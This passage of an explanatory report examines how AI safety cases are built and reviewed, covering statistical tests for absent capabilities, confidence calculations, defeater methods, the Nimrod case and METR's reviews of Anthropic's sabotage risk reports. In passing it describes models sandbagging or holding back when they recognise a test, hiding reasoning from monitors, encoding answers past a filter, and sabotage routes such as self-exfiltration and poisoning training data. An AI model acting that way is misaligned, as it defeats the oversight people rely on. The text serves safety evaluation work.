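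The developer also has to fix the number of trials in advance. A plan that allows one success needs 473 trials for the 1% limit. Suppose the developer plans 299 trials, sees one success, and then continues to 473 hoping to see no more. A model with a true rate of 1% can then pass with either no successes in 299 trials or one in 473, so it will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi work out exact tests of this kind in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They also give a valid way to stop early, the sequential probability ratio test. After each trial, the tester compares how likely the results so far would be from a model at the limit and from one safely below it, and stops once the ratio is extreme enough in either direction. When the capability is absent, this gives the same guarantees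 with up to 40% fewer trials on average. For the 1% limit, it still needs at least 299 straight failures to conclude that the capability is absent, because a model at the limit would produce any shorter run more than 5% of the time. The saving therefore comes only from longer tests that tolerate an occasional success. Those are often the better tests, since a model with a true rate of only 0.1% would succeed at least once in 299 trials, and so not pass the strict test, about a quarter of the time.

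### Several capabilities and many attempts

A developer that tests five capabilities at the 5% level has up to a 25% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the error level by the number of tests, so the developer tests each capability at the 1% level. This raises the number of failures in a row needed to support a 1% limit on the success rate from 299 to 459. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also cover the Simes correction, which considers the results together and is usually less strict.

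Whether the developer needs a correction depends on what it will do with the results. If it acts on each result separately, for instance by removing a filter for every capability it has ruled out, one wrong result does harm, so the correction is worth making. If it will release the model only when all five tests are clean, it doesn't need the correction, because a model with any of the capabilities would be released only if the test for that capability missed it, which happens at most 5% of the time.

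The choice of limit matters more than the correction. Someone who can make 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To hold that person's overall chance to 5%, the developer needs a limit of about 0.05% per attempt. That takes roughly 5,800 test trials without a success, or about 58 for every attempt the attacker can make. This much testing is feasible for short questions that software can grade. For AISI's network attack, where each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens, even 299 attempts could use almost 30 billion tokens.

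Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a capability are underpowered, meaning they had too few trials to support the claims based on them. This result depends on thresholds that the accompanying policy claims only imply, so a developer could reply that it had a higher rate in mind. The developer would then have to state that rate, which a reviewer would want to see anyway.

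### What the bound leaves out

A run of 299 failures only puts an upper limit on M's success rate at a proxy task in one setup, so it doesn't show how often M could help with an attack. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of testing whether a model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen, as a proxy for helping an amateur build a bioweapon. Adding questions would make the score more precise but wouldn't make it a better proxy. If each question has four options, guessing alone gives a score of about 25%, so zero successes is the wrong result to look for.

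The paper also prefers evaluations that record gradual improvement, for example through milestones, to those that record only pass or fail. This matters when the claim is that a model lacks a capability. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed AISI's 32-step network attack, but it averaged 16 steps. Counting only completed attacks would have given it the same score, zero, as a model that could not get past the first step.

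Weak elicitation causes a different error. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) presents a theoretical model of testing that includes a "test sensitivity", the rate at which testers detect that a system can reach a given level of danger. If the testers' prompts and tools succeed only a fifth as often as a skilled attacker's would, an upper limit of 1% in the test means an upper limit of 5% for the attacker. If the prompts never work, or the model is failing on purpose, the sensitivity is zero and the developer learns nothing from the number of failures. In the paper's theoretical model, sensitivity can also vary with the level of danger, so a developer that has measured it on easy tasks cannot assume it holds for harder ones.

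The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the developer reaches 300 trials by running each of 30 problems ten times. If M's attempts at any one problem always succeed or fail together, the other nine attempts add no information, and the developer effectively has 30 trials. It can then claim a limit of 9.5% rather than 1%. The correct limit is usually between the two, and the developer can estimate it by checking how much results vary between attempts at the same problem. This check wouldn't reveal a fault shared by every trial, such as broken agent software.

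The statistics therefore support only C5 in the argument about M. Thousands more trials would not change the support for C4 (proxy validity) or C6 (elicitation).

### From one claim to the whole argument

The 5% error level is also not the probability that M has the capability. Suppose a reviewer thinks M either succeeds 1% of the time or cannot do the task at all, and considers the two equally likely. After 299 failures, her probability that M has the capability should be just under 5%. If she had started at 90% because M's predecessor had the capability, the same failures would lower it only to 31%. To say how confident anyone should be in a claim, the developer needs to judge what was likely before the test.

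Once each claim has a probability, reviewers can combine them. Suppose an argument needs ten sub-claims to all be true, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

Sub-claims often aren't independent, but we can still set a lower limit on the chance that all of them are true. If each of ten sub-claims has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of those chances, 50%, so the chance that all ten are true is at least 50%. It is exactly 50% if no two can be false together. It rises to 95% if a single mistake would make all ten false and nothing else could make any of them false. With the individual chances fixed, more overlap between the ways the sub-claims can fail makes it more likely that all of them are true.

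Either way, ten claims that each look solid together give an overall confidence not far from 50%. To reach 95% overall, the reviewer would need about 99.5% confidence in each claim.

Neither calculation covers a sub-claim that nobody wrote down. Both give the chance that the ten listed claims are true, and the top claim follows only if those ten are enough. Leaving a claim out raises the calculated probability. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of four claims at the bottom of the argument about M but only 50% confident in C4. If we treat the five claims as independent, the chance that all of them are true is 41%. If the developer deletes C4, the figure rises to 81%, even though the argument is now worse. The developer could add a claim that the list is complete and give that a probability too, but it would have less evidence for that probability than for any of the others.

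### Putting numbers on a cyber argument

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases, to the branch of the cyber inability template about novel attacks. It develops the claim that the developer would detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days. That claim rests on three sub-claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, the developer revises the safety case within the next five, and the developer takes the model offline within one more.

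This small fragment needs seven probabilities. Three are for how well the evidence supports each sub-claim, three are for conditions on that evidence, such as whether a shutdown drill resembles a real emergency, and one is for whether the three steps follow each other without delay. Barrett and colleagues chose values between 60% and 90% for illustration. Multiplying them gives 17% confidence that the developer would meet the seven-day limit. The doubts (100% minus each probability) add up to more than 100%, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is zero. To reach 95% confidence, each of the seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3%.

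The inputs were made up, so the 17% is not a finding about any developer. The 99.3% doesn't depend on them and is more useful. Few people could honestly claim to be 99.3% sure that executives would switch off a profitable product within a day. A full safety case would have many more than seven such judgements, and Barrett and colleagues note that even 95% overall confidence may be too low where the harm could be severe.

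### Language models as a panel of judges

Forecasters sometimes make judgements of this kind using the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues had no access to a panel of experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each copy played one of 40 roles, such as a macroeconomist or a policy analyst. The panel answered in up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its answers fell below ten percentage points.

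They first tried the panel on 100 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. This result is encouraging but limited, because a forecaster who always gives the average rate is also well calibrated but can't tell one case from another.

The panel then estimated how likely each of eight objections to the cyber template was to hold up. Seven came out between 62% and 73%, including that harm may spread faster than monitoring can detect it (71%) and that attackers may have better data for training the model than the testers did (73%). The eighth, that a scheming model could defeat fine-tuning, came out at 19%. If the estimates are accurate and the objections are independent, the chance that none of the eight holds up is about 0.03%. Barrett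 and colleagues expect that a developer could address most of the objections with more work on the safety case.

Barrett and colleagues see the small variation between repeated runs, four to seven percentage points, as a strength, because a third party could reproduce the estimates. But 50 copies of one model share the same training and blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people. The Metaculus test doesn't settle the matter either, because it used events that had clearly happened or not, and there is no date on which anyone can check an objection such as "evaluators may bias tasks under pressure". For now, Barrett and colleagues would use human experts, perhaps with help from language models.

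They are also cautious about the final number, which they conclude is most useful for comparisons, such as deciding which doubt to investigate first. In their example, answering the objection that attacks can go unnoticed for weeks raises confidence from 17% to 25%, while answering the objection that executives may resist a shutdown raises it only to 20%. Even this ranking depends on guesses about how much each answer would help. Practitioners are more sceptical. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive view.

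### Formulas that hide a gap

Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, had already examined whether such calculations can be trusted. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017) reviewed twelve techniques. For each one, they tried to reproduce the inventors' own example, then altered it to see whether the technique would give an implausible answer. They found implausible answers for nine. The other three could not be tested this way, because two came without a worked example and the third had one that was unsuitable for altering.

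The most worrying counterexamples concern missing evidence. In one technique, confidence that a system is safe depends partly on confidence that the list of its hazards is complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. A developer could therefore be almost certain that it had overlooked a hazard and still report high confidence in safety. In other techniques, many strong sub-claims can hide one very weak one.

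Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence in favour of the techniques and found little. Most papers offered a single example with a plausible result. One reported an experiment with 31 master's students, and another surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway conclude that numerical techniques need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service. A counterexample shows that a technique can fail, but not how often it fails or whether unaided judgement is any better. But Graydon and Holloway put the burden of proof on the people proposing the technique, as a safety case does.

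Bloomfield and Rushby, who invented Assurance 2.0, have since replied in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025). They no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts as a general method, because the resulting confidence in the top claim of a large argument is always very low and hardly depends on the argument's structure. They propose choosing a formula according to why an argument has several sub-claims. The table gives their results for one example with three sub-claims, held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

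| How the three sub-claims relate | Confidence in the claim above them |
|---|---|
| All are needed, and nothing is known about how they depend on each other | At least 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before (using 89% and 95% for the later two, given the earlier ones) | 76% |
| They cover separate cases of equal weight | 85% |
| They answer the same doubts, so the weaker two add nothing | 90% |
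| They are independent lines of support for the same claim | 99.7% |

The choice of formula moves the answer from 55% to 99.7%, so a developer that wants a high number can get one by choosing the formula that gives it. A developer that chooses the last row is claiming that three kinds of evidence fail independently, and would need evidence for that claim. The new method doesn't raise the figure for Barrett's fragment, because each of its three steps builds on the one before, and Bloomfield and Rushby find that multiplication is exactly right for it.

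They answer the counterexamples by saying that nobody should calculate anything until reviewers have judged the argument logically sound. A very weak sub-claim, or a hazard list that is almost certainly incomplete, would have failed that review. They also multiply the result by the confidence that the list is complete, so a confidence of 0.01% would bring the total close to zero. This fixes the arithmetic, but finding gaps still depends entirely on the earlier review. Reviewers who wrongly accept a hazard list as complete are likely to give it a high probability too.

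### Whether estimating helps anyway

Another defence of these numbers is that making the estimates improves the argument even if the result is unreliable. Barrett and colleagues found numerical confidence hard to establish but thought that estimating it could lead to a better safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that choosing values "forces serious consideration of the interdependencies among subclaims". The values in their software-testing example were "plucked from the air", but working with them showed that the whole argument depended on an unexamined assumption that the standard for judging test results was correct.

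For M, a reviewer who has to write down a probability for C4 will ask what it is based on and discover that no study supports it. However, a reviewer who asked for the evidence behind every claim would have found the same gap, and neither paper compares teams that made estimates with teams that only reviewed the argument. People also tend to keep using a number after the discussion that produced it is forgotten. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather and managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. They contrast this with the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which officials interpreted the verbal estimate "fair chance" in different ways. A developer could avoid both problems by publishing the estimate for each claim with the reasons for it, without an overall estimate.

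Rough numbers are most useful for showing how much confidence a claim about very small risks would need. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a calculation that allows for the argument itself being wrong:

Overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose a developer argues that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is one in ten million, the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in the argument, and the risk would be one in ten thousand if it were wrong. The overall risk is then about one in 200,000, some fifty times what the developer claimed, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. For the overall risk to be below one in five million, twice the claimed figure, the reviewers would need to be about 99.9% confident in the whole argument.

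## How do reviewers find gaps, and why do they miss them?

Reviewers can justify that much confidence only by looking hard for ways the argument could be wrong. Reading it through without finding an objection is weak evidence that it is sound, because a missing claim isn't on the page to object to. Several methods help reviewers decide where to look and how to handle doubts, but none guarantees that they will think of the right ones.

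### Claims, evidence and the steps between them

A defeater can attack any of three things, according to Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*. A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to a claim. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a circumstance in which the evidence is sound but the conclusion may still be false. The argument about M is open to all three:

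- **Claim.** The developer claims that M cannot supply the help an attacker needs (C3). An outside specialist gets M to explain the hardest step of one of the routes.
- **Evidence.** M solved 6 of 60 problems. The testers ran an earlier version of M, from before its last month of training.
- **Step.** The score is accurate, but the attack requires a skill that none of the 60 problems tests.

The right response depends on whether the reviewer has challenged the claim, the evidence or a step in the argument. If a counterexample to the claim holds up, the developer has to change M, its protections or the claim. If the evidence is faulty, rerunning the test is often enough. A faulty step, like those at C4, C6 and C7, needs a different kind of evidence.

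### Counting the doubts that remain

Goodenough and colleagues used these distinctions to build a method they later called eliminative argumentation. It comes from Francis Bacon's idea that a theory gains support as people rule out reasons it might be false. A successful test therefore counts as support only once somebody has named the doubt it removes.

Their example is a medical device with a keypad, and the claim is that the keypad's markings are unambiguous. The method goes as follows:

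1. Ask what would show that the claim is false. Experts might find ambiguous markings, or users might press the wrong keys because of them.
2. Find evidence against each possibility. The developer has an expert review that found no ambiguities, and logs that show no user errors.
3. Look for faults in that evidence. The experts may have reviewed an old design, or the logs may be inaccurate.
4. Ask how the evidence could be right and the claim still false. The review process may have been poor, there may have been too few trials, or the users or the conditions of use may have been unusual.
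5. Answer each remaining doubt, refine it into narrower ones, or mark it as open. Stop when no further doubt is credible.
6. Count the doubts at the ends of the branches, and how many of them the developer has removed.

The keypad argument ends in six doubts, and the developer has removed four of them. Goodenough and colleagues write this as 4|6 and stress that it is neither a fraction nor a probability. The two remaining doubts are that the users or the conditions in the trials may have been atypical. An AI developer has the same problem if its red team is a few contractors working for two weeks.

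The table applies the method to C3, with M's score as the evidence. It assumes the developer has already checked which version the testers used and how the software graded the answers.

| Doubt | Target | What would remove it | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| The testers used an earlier version of M | Evidence | A record of the version tested | Removed |
| The software marked correct answers as wrong | Evidence | A person's check of the answers | Removed |
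| Specialists can get the help from M in ordinary conversation | Claim | Failed attempts by specialists, with M's refusals switched off | Open |
| The attack requires a skill that the problems don't test | Step | A study comparing scores with success at harmless laboratory work | Open |
| Better prompts or further training would raise the score | Step | Fine-tuning on similar tasks | Open |
| M recognised the test and held back | Step | Repeated tests with signs of awareness suppressed | Open |

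The result is 2|6, meaning that two of six doubts have been removed. The developer could raise it to 12|16 by adding ten trivial doubts and removing them all, but the same four doubts would still be open. Goodenough and colleagues therefore care more about the remaining doubts than about the total.

Even the number of open doubts is a crude measure. It counts a few misgraded answers the same as a missing skill, even though only the missing skill could invalidate the whole argument. It also depends on how hard people looked for doubts. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt", but a count of zero shows only that no recorded doubts remain. The list in the table is more useful than the score because each open row identifies a piece of missing evidence.

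### Assurance 2.0

The method that Barrett and colleagues applied to the cyber template places more emphasis on the steps between claims. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) require every step to be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the claim above them must be too. If the lower claims merely suggest it, they think the step is either mistaken or missing a claim. With this strict rule, a reviewer who vaguely feels that an argument is thin can look for a specific missing claim.

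An author may use only five types of step: splitting a claim into parts, making a vague claim precise, replacing one claim with another that implies it, calculating a value, and introducing evidence. Each step needs a written justification and may also need a "side-claim" stating what has to be true for the step to work. For example, if the author argues for safety one hazard at a time, the side-claim is that the list includes every hazard and that the argument also considers hazards in combination.

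The author presents evidence in two steps, first stating what somebody measured and then the useful conclusion that follows from it. For M, the measured claim is that M solved 6 of 60 problems, and the useful claim is that M cannot supply the help an attacker needs. Writing the two claims separately makes C4 hard to overlook, because the author has to justify moving from the first to the second.

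Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the danger with an example from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes, but it had counted bullet holes only in the planes that returned from combat. The fuselage seemed to need armour most because it had 1.73 holes per square foot, compared with 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended armour where the returning planes had the fewest holes, because planes hit there had mostly been lost. A developer that studies only the attacks its filter caught could make the same mistake and strengthen the filter against methods that already fail.

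To judge whether evidence supports a claim, reviewers should also ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure, which the codebreaker I. J. Good developed during the war, is the logarithm of a ratio:

log [ P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false) ]

C6 is the claim that the testers drew out M's best performance, and the evidence for it is a log of prompts from two days of testing. If no better prompt exists, the testers were certain not to find one. If one does exist, they might still miss it, say, 80% of the time. The log is then only 1.25 times as likely if C6 is true as if it is false, so it should barely change a reviewer's confidence in C6. The 80% is invented, but a reviewer needs only a rough estimate to see that the log is weak evidence.

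### What happens to a doubt

In Assurance 2.0, anyone can attach a doubt to any part of the diagram, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". According to Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, the affected claim then counts as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. The developer cannot call the safety case complete until somebody has dealt with the doubt.

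Somebody therefore has to investigate the doubt. They may dismiss it, or sharpen it into a defeater with its own argument. If that argument succeeds, the developer has to change the safety case and perhaps the system. If it fails, the defeater can stay in the file as a comment, so later reviewers with the same worry can see the answer.

A claim can be unsupported without being false. If a study showed that success on M's proxy tasks is unrelated to success in a laboratory, C4 would be false, but the developer still wouldn't know whether M can help an attacker. Because the burden of proof is on the developer, an unsupported claim is as much a reason not to release M as a false one. But an unsupported claim needs more evidence, while a false one may require a safer model.

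A developer may also leave a doubt open if the risk of being wrong about it is below "some threshold for concern". Bloomfield and Rushby want the developer to also consider these doubts together, because ten minor doubts may be acceptable where a hundred would not be. A developer whose policy doesn't define "acceptable" has no threshold to compare its open doubts with.

The method has two weaknesses as a way of finding gaps. First, its accompanying software treats every step as sound until someone attaches a doubt, called a defeater. The designers chose this over a tick box for reviewers because a defeater records the reason for an objection, but it means that a step three experts have approved looks the same as one nobody has read. Second, the method organises doubts but does not generate them. Bloomfield and colleagues leave the systematic search for defeaters to a separate document.

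AI systems may also be unable to meet the standard set by Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to be confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision, and they think this takes a "near-complete understanding" of how the system works. They were writing mainly about conventional systems such as flight controls. Nobody understands a large language model that well, so reviewers who applied Assurance 2.0 honestly to M would probably be left with doubts too serious to accept.

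### Checks for common fallacies

Reviewers can also generate doubts by starting from mistakes that people have made before. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, had two reviewers read three published safety arguments. These covered flying aircraft closer together vertically in European airspace, managing that airspace as a whole, and storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay. The reviewers found faulty reasoning in all three, though only two instances in the waste store argument. The paper lists 33 fallacies in eight groups, drawn from these reviews and from logic textbooks.

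Most of the list reduces to a few questions that a reviewer can ask at each step. The examples about M are invented.

- **Is the evidence about this claim?** In the vertical-separation argument, four statements supported the claim that the design of the pilots' training was valid. Three of them said only that somebody had specified parts of the training. M's developer would make this mistake if it cited the existence of a testing policy as evidence that the tests were good.
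- **Does the argument treat "nobody found a problem" as "there is no problem"?** Four testers who find no way around M's filter in an afternoon have shown very little.
- **Are there enough cases, and are they typical?** A refusal rate based on 100 blunt requests may not apply to a patient user who disguises them.
- **Has anyone tested the parts together?** The whole-airspace argument covered each region separately and ignored what happens when controllers hand an aircraft from one region to another. M and its filter could each pass their own tests, yet fail when M answers in a code that the filter cannot read.
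- **Does a test setting stand in for the real one, and has anyone shown that they match?** This is C4 again.
- **What counts against the claim, and where does the argument deal with it?** An early run in which M solved 20 problems belongs in the safety case even if the developer can explain it.
- **Do the important words keep one meaning?** A "novice" might be a member of the public in the threat model and a biology graduate in the experiment.
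- **Would the claim be true whatever happened?** If the developer defines dangerous answers as those its filter blocks, the filter will block every dangerous answer.

The two reviewers often disagreed about where the fallacies were. In the vertical-separation argument, one found 15 and the other 18, but only four were the same. This was partly because one reviewer stopped noting a repeated mistake after its first few appearances. But each reviewer also flagged two passages as ambiguous, and neither flagged a passage the other had.

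The overlap between two reviewers' findings gives a rough idea of how many fallacies both missed. In the whole-airspace argument, reviewer A found 10 fallacies and reviewer B found 8, with 4 in common, so A found half of B's. If A also found half of all the fallacies, the total was about 20, and both reviewers missed about 6. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. The calculation assumes that the reviewers worked independently and that every fallacy was equally easy to spot. Some are harder to spot than others, so the true number was probably higher. An AI developer could make the same estimate by having two people review its safety case separately and comparing their lists before they talk.

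Greenwell and colleagues also left out some fallacies. They assumed that people who write safety arguments don't set out to deceive, and they excluded wishful thinking because nobody is likely to write "this is safe because we want it to be". That is reasonable for a list of faults in written arguments, but wishful thinking can determine which evidence people collect without appearing in the text.

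### Language models that look for defeaters

Reviewing safety arguments by hand takes a lot of work and expensive expertise, as Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues point out in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. Language models are a cheap alternative. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) report what is, to their knowledge, the first experiment to measure how well these models find defeaters.

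In one study, researchers tested GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on two safety cases for which people had already written defeaters. One covers the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, with 61 claims and 103 defeaters. The other is a fragment about the battery of a small drone, with 6 claims and 20 defeaters. The prompt told the model to act as an expert safety analyst and find every defeater for one claim at a time. The prompt included no worked examples or further information about either system. Two of the researchers then compared the model's answers with the human lists.

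In both safety cases, the model fully identified more than half of the known defeaters and partly identified more than a third. It missed 17 of the 123. When the researchers asked for more ideas about the drone, it produced five plausible defeaters that were not on their list. One was that the drone might use up its battery dodging obstacles such as attacking birds, which does happen.

Counting the misses understates how much they matter for AI safety cases. GPT-3.5 did worst on defeaters that questioned a claim's assumptions. One CERN claim was about how the protection system responds when it loses a certain signal. The human analysts asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, but GPT-3.5 didn't. C4, the largest gap in M's argument, is an assumption of the same kind.

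The study also doesn't report a false-alarm rate. Gohar and Lutz mention that some suggestions were redundant or far-fetched, such as defeaters about budget constraints, but not how many. A model that lists fifty doubts for every claim will match most of a human list just because it lists so many, and somebody then has to read the rest. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5 and would probably miss less, but a developer relying on one would have to measure both its misses and its false alarms. The developer would also have to choose the model with care, because M can't independently review a safety case about whether M can be trusted.

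### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft had a recent safety case meant to identify and assess hazards of this kind, and its failure had little to do with subtle logic.

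BAE Systems, which manufactured the Nimrod aircraft, did most of the work on its safety case between 2001 and 2005 for a team at the Ministry of Defence. Haddon-Cave found that the company had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", yet presented the task as complete. Nobody had properly assessed the hazard that probably destroyed a Nimrod in 2006.

Two sets of reviewers could have stopped this. The ministry's team had given the project to a fairly junior person with too little supervision, and it accepted the result. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the defence technology company acting as independent adviser, had supported signing off the reports without reading them or checking the work. The gaps were on record and a reader could have found them by counting, but marking every open hazard with a hollow diamond would not have helped reviewers who didn't look at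 the diagram.

Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", since it had flown for some 30 years. When people already assume a system is safe, they write the safety case to document that belief, and they treat an open hazard as unfinished paperwork rather than a possible cause of death. An AI developer could easily make the same assumption about a new model because the previous one caused no disaster. That would be even weaker evidence than the Nimrod's record, because the previous model may have been in use for only a few months and the new one can do more.

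### Does the format encourage bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that asking a team to show its system is safe leads to confirmation bias, because the team will look for evidence of safety and nearly always find some. She prefers methods that start by asking how the system could cause harm. Gohar and Lutz cite the Nimrod as an example of this bias.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a similar objection about AI companies. He expects safety cases to have bad effects on their researchers' thinking, by leading them to argue that a model is safe when they should be collecting evidence about its risks. He also worries about tests that would go into a safety case if the model passed but wouldn't change anyone's plans if it failed, which means they aren't really evidence either way.

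Joshua Clymer, whose 2024 paper proposed safety cases for AI, has had the opposite experience. He says working on them helped him understand some risks more clearly, such as problems too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear after release. Both views could be right, since Clymer was exploring what an argument would need, with no product to launch, whereas Greenblatt is thinking of employees whose company wants to release the model.

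One remedy is an independent challenger. Barrett and colleagues recommend "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the company, whose goal is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. Outsiders don't share the developer's blind spots. METR, for example, already reviews some of Anthropic's risk reports. But the Nimrod also had an independent adviser, so independence isn't enough. The challenger also needs time, access to the evidence and a duty to publish or at least record what it checked. Greenwell's reviewers disagreed with each other, which is a reason to have more than one challenger.

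Someone can also write the opposing case. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the software company BlackBerry QNX adopted eliminative argumentation and asked its engineers to argue that their system was unsafe, so that confirmation bias would help them find problems. This is a vendor's account of its own practice, and the engineers presumably still want the doubts to go away. A separate team would have less reason to be lenient with the system.

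Clymer and colleagues suggested a similar approach for AI, in which reviewers would read a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence, among others, has already considered risk cases and rejected them. They add that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This is a stronger objection to using a risk case alone than to using the two together. If the developer's safety case left out the 20 problems that M solved in an early run, a rival team with access to the records would have a strong reason to mention them.

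Feakins and colleagues answer Greenblatt differently. They agree that a safety case can become "paper safety", an exercise in approving what a company has already decided, and they see his objection as a version of an old debate in their field. They think the objection applies to late-stage safety cases, which they also criticise, and that a developer that collects evidence about risks throughout development would be doing what Greenblatt wants.

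This is a good answer to the complaint about timing, because a test has more influence in March than in the week before a September release. But the bias remains, since the same company chooses which tests to run in March. A dated record of every test, including the failures, would help, because a challenger could then compare the tests the developer ran with the ones it reported.

### Evidence that safety cases improve decisions

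Little is known about whether any of this leads to better decisions. In a study for NASA published in 2017, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 publications and interviewed about a dozen practitioners. They identified seven main benefits claimed for the method and set out the evidence for and against each. Most of the available evidence was experience and expert opinion. There are almost no controlled comparisons, in which similar teams make decisions about similar systems with and without a safety case.

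Such comparisons are hard to make in the industries where the method developed. Disasters are rare, and an industry that adopts safety cases usually changes its regulator, training and equipment at about the same time. If accidents then decline, nobody can say how much the safety cases contributed. The Nimrod crash is equally weak evidence against safety cases, because a review of one crash doesn't show how many others they prevented.

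The narrower question of whether safety cases help reviewers find gaps would be much easier to test. Researchers could take the evidence for one AI model and plant a dozen gaps in it, such as an irrelevant proxy task or a test of the wrong version. Half the reviewers would get the evidence as a safety case and half as an ordinary system card. The researchers would then count the gaps each group found, the false alarms it raised, and the reviewers in it who would have approved the release.

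## What did outside reviewers find missing in Anthropic's risk reports?

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk three times, covering a pilot report on sabotage risk (October 2025), a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026), and the section on automated research in Anthropic's first company-wide Risk Report (May 2026). METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion each time, but it thought less of the supporting argument with each review. In the third, it found that the report's evidence did not establish the conclusion.

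Anthropic wrote the pilot report to practice for obligations that its Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose, according to the company's announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic called it a risk report, rather than an affirmative case, because it was not claiming to have met a risk threshold set in advance. Without such a threshold, reviewers can look for gaps in the argument but can't check whether "very low" risk is low enough.

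### How METR rates a claim

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) introduced a rating scheme that the later reviews also use. METR rates each important claim separately for information, rigour and agreement. The information rating depends on whether Anthropic explains its evidence clearly or leaves out details it could easily share. The rigour rating depends on whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether Anthropic is realistic about how strong that reasoning is. The agreement rating depends on whether METR believes the claim, based on evidence "from other sources" as well as evidence in the report.

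The ratings can therefore differ. If M's developer published complete records of the 60 laboratory problems but no study linking them to real laboratory work, a reviewer could rate the information as sufficient but find a significant problem with the rigour. The same reviewer could still agree that M can't supply the help an attacker needs, having separately watched specialists fail to get useful help from M.

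METR rates problems with a report's information or rigour as minor, significant or critical. A significant problem creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't change METR's view of the report's main conclusion, while a critical one would make METR disagree with that conclusion. None of the three reviews lists a critical problem. This doesn't show that the reports' arguments are strong, because the severity of a problem depends on what else METR knows. If METR already has good outside evidence that a conclusion is true, even a very weak argument for it will have no critical problems.

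### The pilot report

Anthropic's top claim was that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions a model takes by itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report considered nine routes to that outcome, such as undermining safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and copying itself out of the company. Three claims were supposed to make all nine unlikely:

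- Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

METR read an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and samples of test data. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. In its answers, Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, so the correction weakened the case for trusting that reasoning. METR couldn't have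 found the problem by reading the report more carefully, because Anthropic hadn't yet checked.

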